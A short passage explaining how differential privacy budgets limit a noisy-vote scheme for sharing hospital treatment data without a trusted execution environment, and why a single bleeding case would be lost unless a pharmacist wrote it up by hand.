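If the company can't offer a TEE, each hospital should send only the result of a noisy vote. At ε = 1 per query, a hospital could answer 11 queries on the same files before its total ε reached 4. That is far too few for a daily advice service but might be enough for a yearly review of treatment guidelines. The vote would almost certainly lose the evidence from a single bleed. The pilot's case would reach the other hospitals only if a pharmacist at Quayside wrote it up by hand, preferably after asking the pilot.
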